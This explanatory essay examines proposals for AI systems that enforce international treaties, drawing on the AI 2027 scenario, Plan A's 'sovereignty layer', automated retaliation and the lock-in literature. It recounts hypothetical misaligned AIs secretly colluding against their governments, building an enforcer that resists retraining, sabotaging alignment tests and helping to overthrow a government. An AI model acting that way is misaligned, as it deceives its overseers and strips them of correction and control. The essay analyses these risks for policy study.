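A treaty-enforcing AI is a system whose overriding task is to detect and stop breaches of an agreement, and which can act against the wishes of the governments that signed it. Its role is larger than that of AI in automated monitoring, but much smaller than that of an AI that governs.

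| System | Who decides whether there is a breach | Who decides the response | Who makes other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring under human command | People, with AI's advice | People | People |
| Treaty-enforcing AI | AI | AI, within the agreement | People |
| AI that governs | AI | AI | AI |

An AI system meant only to monitor a treaty can end up enforcing it. If officials have only hours to respond and cannot follow the evidence, they may approve whatever the system recommends, which in effect makes it the enforcer. An enforcer's mandate can also grow. In a discussion of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario with several rival AI systems, one reader imagines an enforcer whose robotic police also protect property rights. An AI that decided who owned what would be doing much of a government's work.

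### The enforcer in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin answered, has two endings. In the happier one, the United States has an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4 by mid-2028, and China has DeepCent-2, which is secretly misaligned. DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge and offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Neither AI trusts the other, so they agree to design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce their bargain. Its first priority is to uphold the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it.

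The two countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. They do this at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the Consensus-1 systems in its own country. This is a clever answer to the problem of hidden chips, provided that nobody can use those chips to build something that defeats Consensus-1.

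The treaty that the governments sign is cover for a private bargain between the two AI systems. The Chinese government thinks it is getting a fair peace, but the mechanism that enforces the treaty also enforces the bargain. Around 2030, AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under obvious American control. China's mistake was to let DeepCent-2 negotiate and design the enforcer on its behalf. In the scenario's other ending, both of the AI systems that design the enforcer are misaligned, and the system they produce, Consensus-1, kills almost everyone.

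The AI Futures Project does not recommend either ending, and its story is not evidence that the events in it are likely. But a real project could have the same weakness if only superintelligent systems can design the enforcer, because governments would have to trust those systems before they had an enforcer to protect them.

### Plan A's sovereignty layer

Plan A would hand over less, and later. Alexander divides government into a "sovereignty layer" and a "policy layer". The sovereignty layer is the final say over a few decisions that could ruin everything, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Around 2040, people would give AI systems control of that layer if they were very certain that the systems were fully aligned. A president or a Chinese leader would still run the country from day to day. But if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the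 AI controlling the missiles would refuse. This is Alexander's own account, which the AI Futures Project has not officially endorsed.

The handover need not lead straight to superintelligence. Alexander thinks trusting a superintelligence requires stronger evidence than trusting systems about as capable as the best human experts. If those systems took until 2100 to be sure a superintelligence could be trusted, he would accept the delay, because they would meanwhile prevent the wars and broken deals that otherwise make a long delay dangerous.

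An AI that can veto missile launches but not order them cannot start a nuclear war. But deterrence requires that somebody fire the missiles if the country is attacked. An AI that always refused would disarm the country, and one that judged which launches were justified would have much more than a veto.

Coups raise a similar difficulty. A president who postpones an election during a war may be protecting the country or seizing power, and honest lawyers could disagree about which. An AI with the power to block coups would have to decide which it was, and nobody could appeal its decision.

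Such judgements depend on values as well as facts. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the plan, one author favours leaving the hardest philosophical questions to AI systems. The author accepts that making the systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, calls this "a big concern", and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully.

The speed of the handover is also in dispute. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to critique drafts of the plan, wanted a slower handover. Mowshowitz agrees with him and says the plan's writers would prefer that too. A slower handover could begin with a narrow, revocable power, such as delaying a missile launch for an hour. People would learn how the system behaved, although good behaviour with a power they can revoke is weak evidence of how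 the system would behave with one they cannot revoke.

### Automatic retaliation

Davidson suggests in his Forethought post that, as the stock of chips grows, governments should automate only the decision whether to bomb a violator's data centres.

This would make the threat much more believable, because no politician could lose their nerve. Davidson thinks the choice between growing hardware and growing software depends on several unknowns, including whether people would ever agree to this.

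The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could retaliate. It built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which by most accounts still left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Perimeter was also designed to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which would be unmistakable. A system enforcing an AI treaty would have a harder task, because violators would try to disguise forbidden research as permitted work.

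The chance of a mistaken attack would grow over time. Suppose a system checks for violations once an hour and wrongly detects one in a million checks. It would have a 0.9% chance of launching a mistaken attack in a year, about 8% in ten years and 58% in a century. If two systems had to agree and their errors were independent, mistaken attacks would almost disappear. But if each missed 10% of real violations, the pair would fail to act on 19% of them. The systems might also share a flaw, in which case the second would add little protection against false alarms.

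A single mistake could lead to both sides losing their computers. If China's system destroyed the American data centres in error, the American system might correctly detect an attack and destroy the Chinese ones. No person would be in a position to question the systems' judgement, as a Soviet officer questioned a missile warning in 1983.

Governments could reduce this danger by automating only the reversible step. The system would withhold the coded messages that keep the suspect's chips running, and people would then decide whether to destroy anything. In a false alarm, the suspect would lose days of computing rather than its data centres. But Davidson fears that a serious violator would already have disabled the shutdown mechanism, so this version would work best against the least determined violators.

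### Why an AI institution might last for millions of years

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a summary of the longer essay *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argues that AGI would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible. An institution built from AI systems could, with high probability, competently pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument has three main premises.

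AI systems can preserve values. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and their successors have different ideas. An AI institution would not need successors, because it could fill every post with copies of the same system. If a copy's outlook changed after long experience, the institution could restart that copy from the original. If a case arose that the founders had not foreseen, it could ask a fresh copy of the original how the rules applied.

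Another premise is that the institution can store this original without errors. It would keep several digital copies in different places, compare them regularly and replace any that differed from the majority. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, the chance that most of them were damaged in the same year would be about one in 100,000. With 11 copies it would be about one in two billion. Adding copies is cheap, so ordinary decay need not limit how long the institution lasts. A faulty repair program could still destroy the original by overwriting every copy at once.

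The remaining premise is that nothing outside the institution disrupts it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. No rebel or foreign army could then defeat it, and sites spread far apart would protect it from most natural disasters. It would still end when usable energy ran out, and a powerful alien civilisation might end it sooner. The founders could also have built in an end date.

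For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing in any given year must be no more than about one in ten million. No human institution has come close to demonstrating that level of reliability. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of the idea was "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 essay supplies much of the missing detail, but it addresses only whether such an institution is possible, not whether anyone will build one or whether doing so would be a good idea.

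The premises fit a treaty enforcer less well than they seem to. A file can stay the same for ever, but the enforcer has to remain stronger than any newcomer. If it never improves, a covert project may eventually overtake it. If it does improve, each new version could have a new flaw. An exact copy of the old version offers only partial protection, because it may not understand the new one. The enforcer could avoid both risks by preventing everyone else from advancing. Davidson raises a modest version of this, in which aligned AI indefinitely enforces a ban on methods that are too dangerous to use.

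The third premise also rules out a true balance of power. To last for millions of years, an enforcer would have to be dominant, because it might lose a war to a serious rival.

### Preserving a mistake

The same stability would preserve a bad rule as reliably as a good one. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they would use force if necessary to reverse revolutions that threatened other states. They considered this a way to keep the peace. The alliance had fallen apart by the Crimean War of the 1850s, and few people now regret its collapse. If the three powers had been able to build an enforcer that never drifted from this policy, it might still be reversing revolutions today.

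A limit on computing could also go wrong even if everyone meant well. In a century, a rule written in FLOP might ban harmless medical research and miss a dangerous system that worked on different principles. An AI enforcer that followed the rule literally would enforce it anyway. One that followed the rule's purpose could adapt, but it would need wide discretion to decide what the founders had wanted, and its decisions would be harder to predict or challenge.

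### What rivals would have to settle first

Both rivals would need convincing proof that the enforcer was aligned. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats ask for access to DeepCent-2 to show that it is misaligned, but the Chinese suspect a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. The tests find nothing wrong, but nobody can tell whether DeepCent-2 sabotaged them. It might be safer for the two countries to build the enforcer together from published code and data, with each checking the work on its own computers.

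Tests alone could not provide the proof. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 crises, inspectors would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, and the system might recognise them as trials. Alignment training also generalises poorly. Alexander's best case is a new kind of AI, more mathematical than today's, that researchers could prove was aligned or at least corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it. Nobody knows whether such a design is possible.

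In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo says that human researchers would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could plausibly do it in a few years. According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work with AI on the problem to reach wrong answers. Soares doubts that they would listen if the honest conclusion was that modern methods could not produce a safe superintelligence. His objection is especially serious for an AI enforcer, because people who were wrongly confident in its alignment might give it powers they could never take back.

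The rivals would also need a way to amend the enforcer's mandate. An easy process would let a faction that briefly controls both governments abolish the treaty, while an almost impossible one would make mistakes permanent. Governments could require approval in three votes, each five years apart. If a harmful amendment had a 20% chance of passing each vote and a useful one had an 80% chance, and the votes were independent, the harmful one would pass all three 0.8% of the time and the useful one 51%. Real votes would be less independent, and a useful amendment would take at least ten years to pass.

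Amendment also works only if people can still change their minds. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* worries that believers will tell their AI assistants to "keep me faithful to X", and that the practice will spread as people compete to show their loyalty. Voters could then lock in their opinions without any treaty. Another reader suggested a worldwide ban on permanent commitments by people unaware of what they were giving up. An enforcer that could influence public opinion might also persuade voters never to amend its mandate.

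The design would also need protection against capture. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders inside AI projects as the greatest source of secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their employees with obedient AI. A chief executive could eventually gain hidden control of military AI. If a government had given the sovereignty layer to such systems, the executive would control both the missiles and the safeguard against coups.

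In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company executives and officials has to approve every change to the instructions that define the AI's behaviour. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so none of them can easily use it to plot against the rest. These rules do less to protect the public from the committee, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power. If only the United States and China designed an AI enforcer, every other country would be in a position similar to the public's.

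The rivals would also have to agree on whether a government could switch the enforcer off. Even an enforcer that only counted chips and shut down illegal ones would sometimes have to overrule an elected government. If that government could switch it off, the enforcer would remain under democratic control, but a rival would have much less reason to rely on it.
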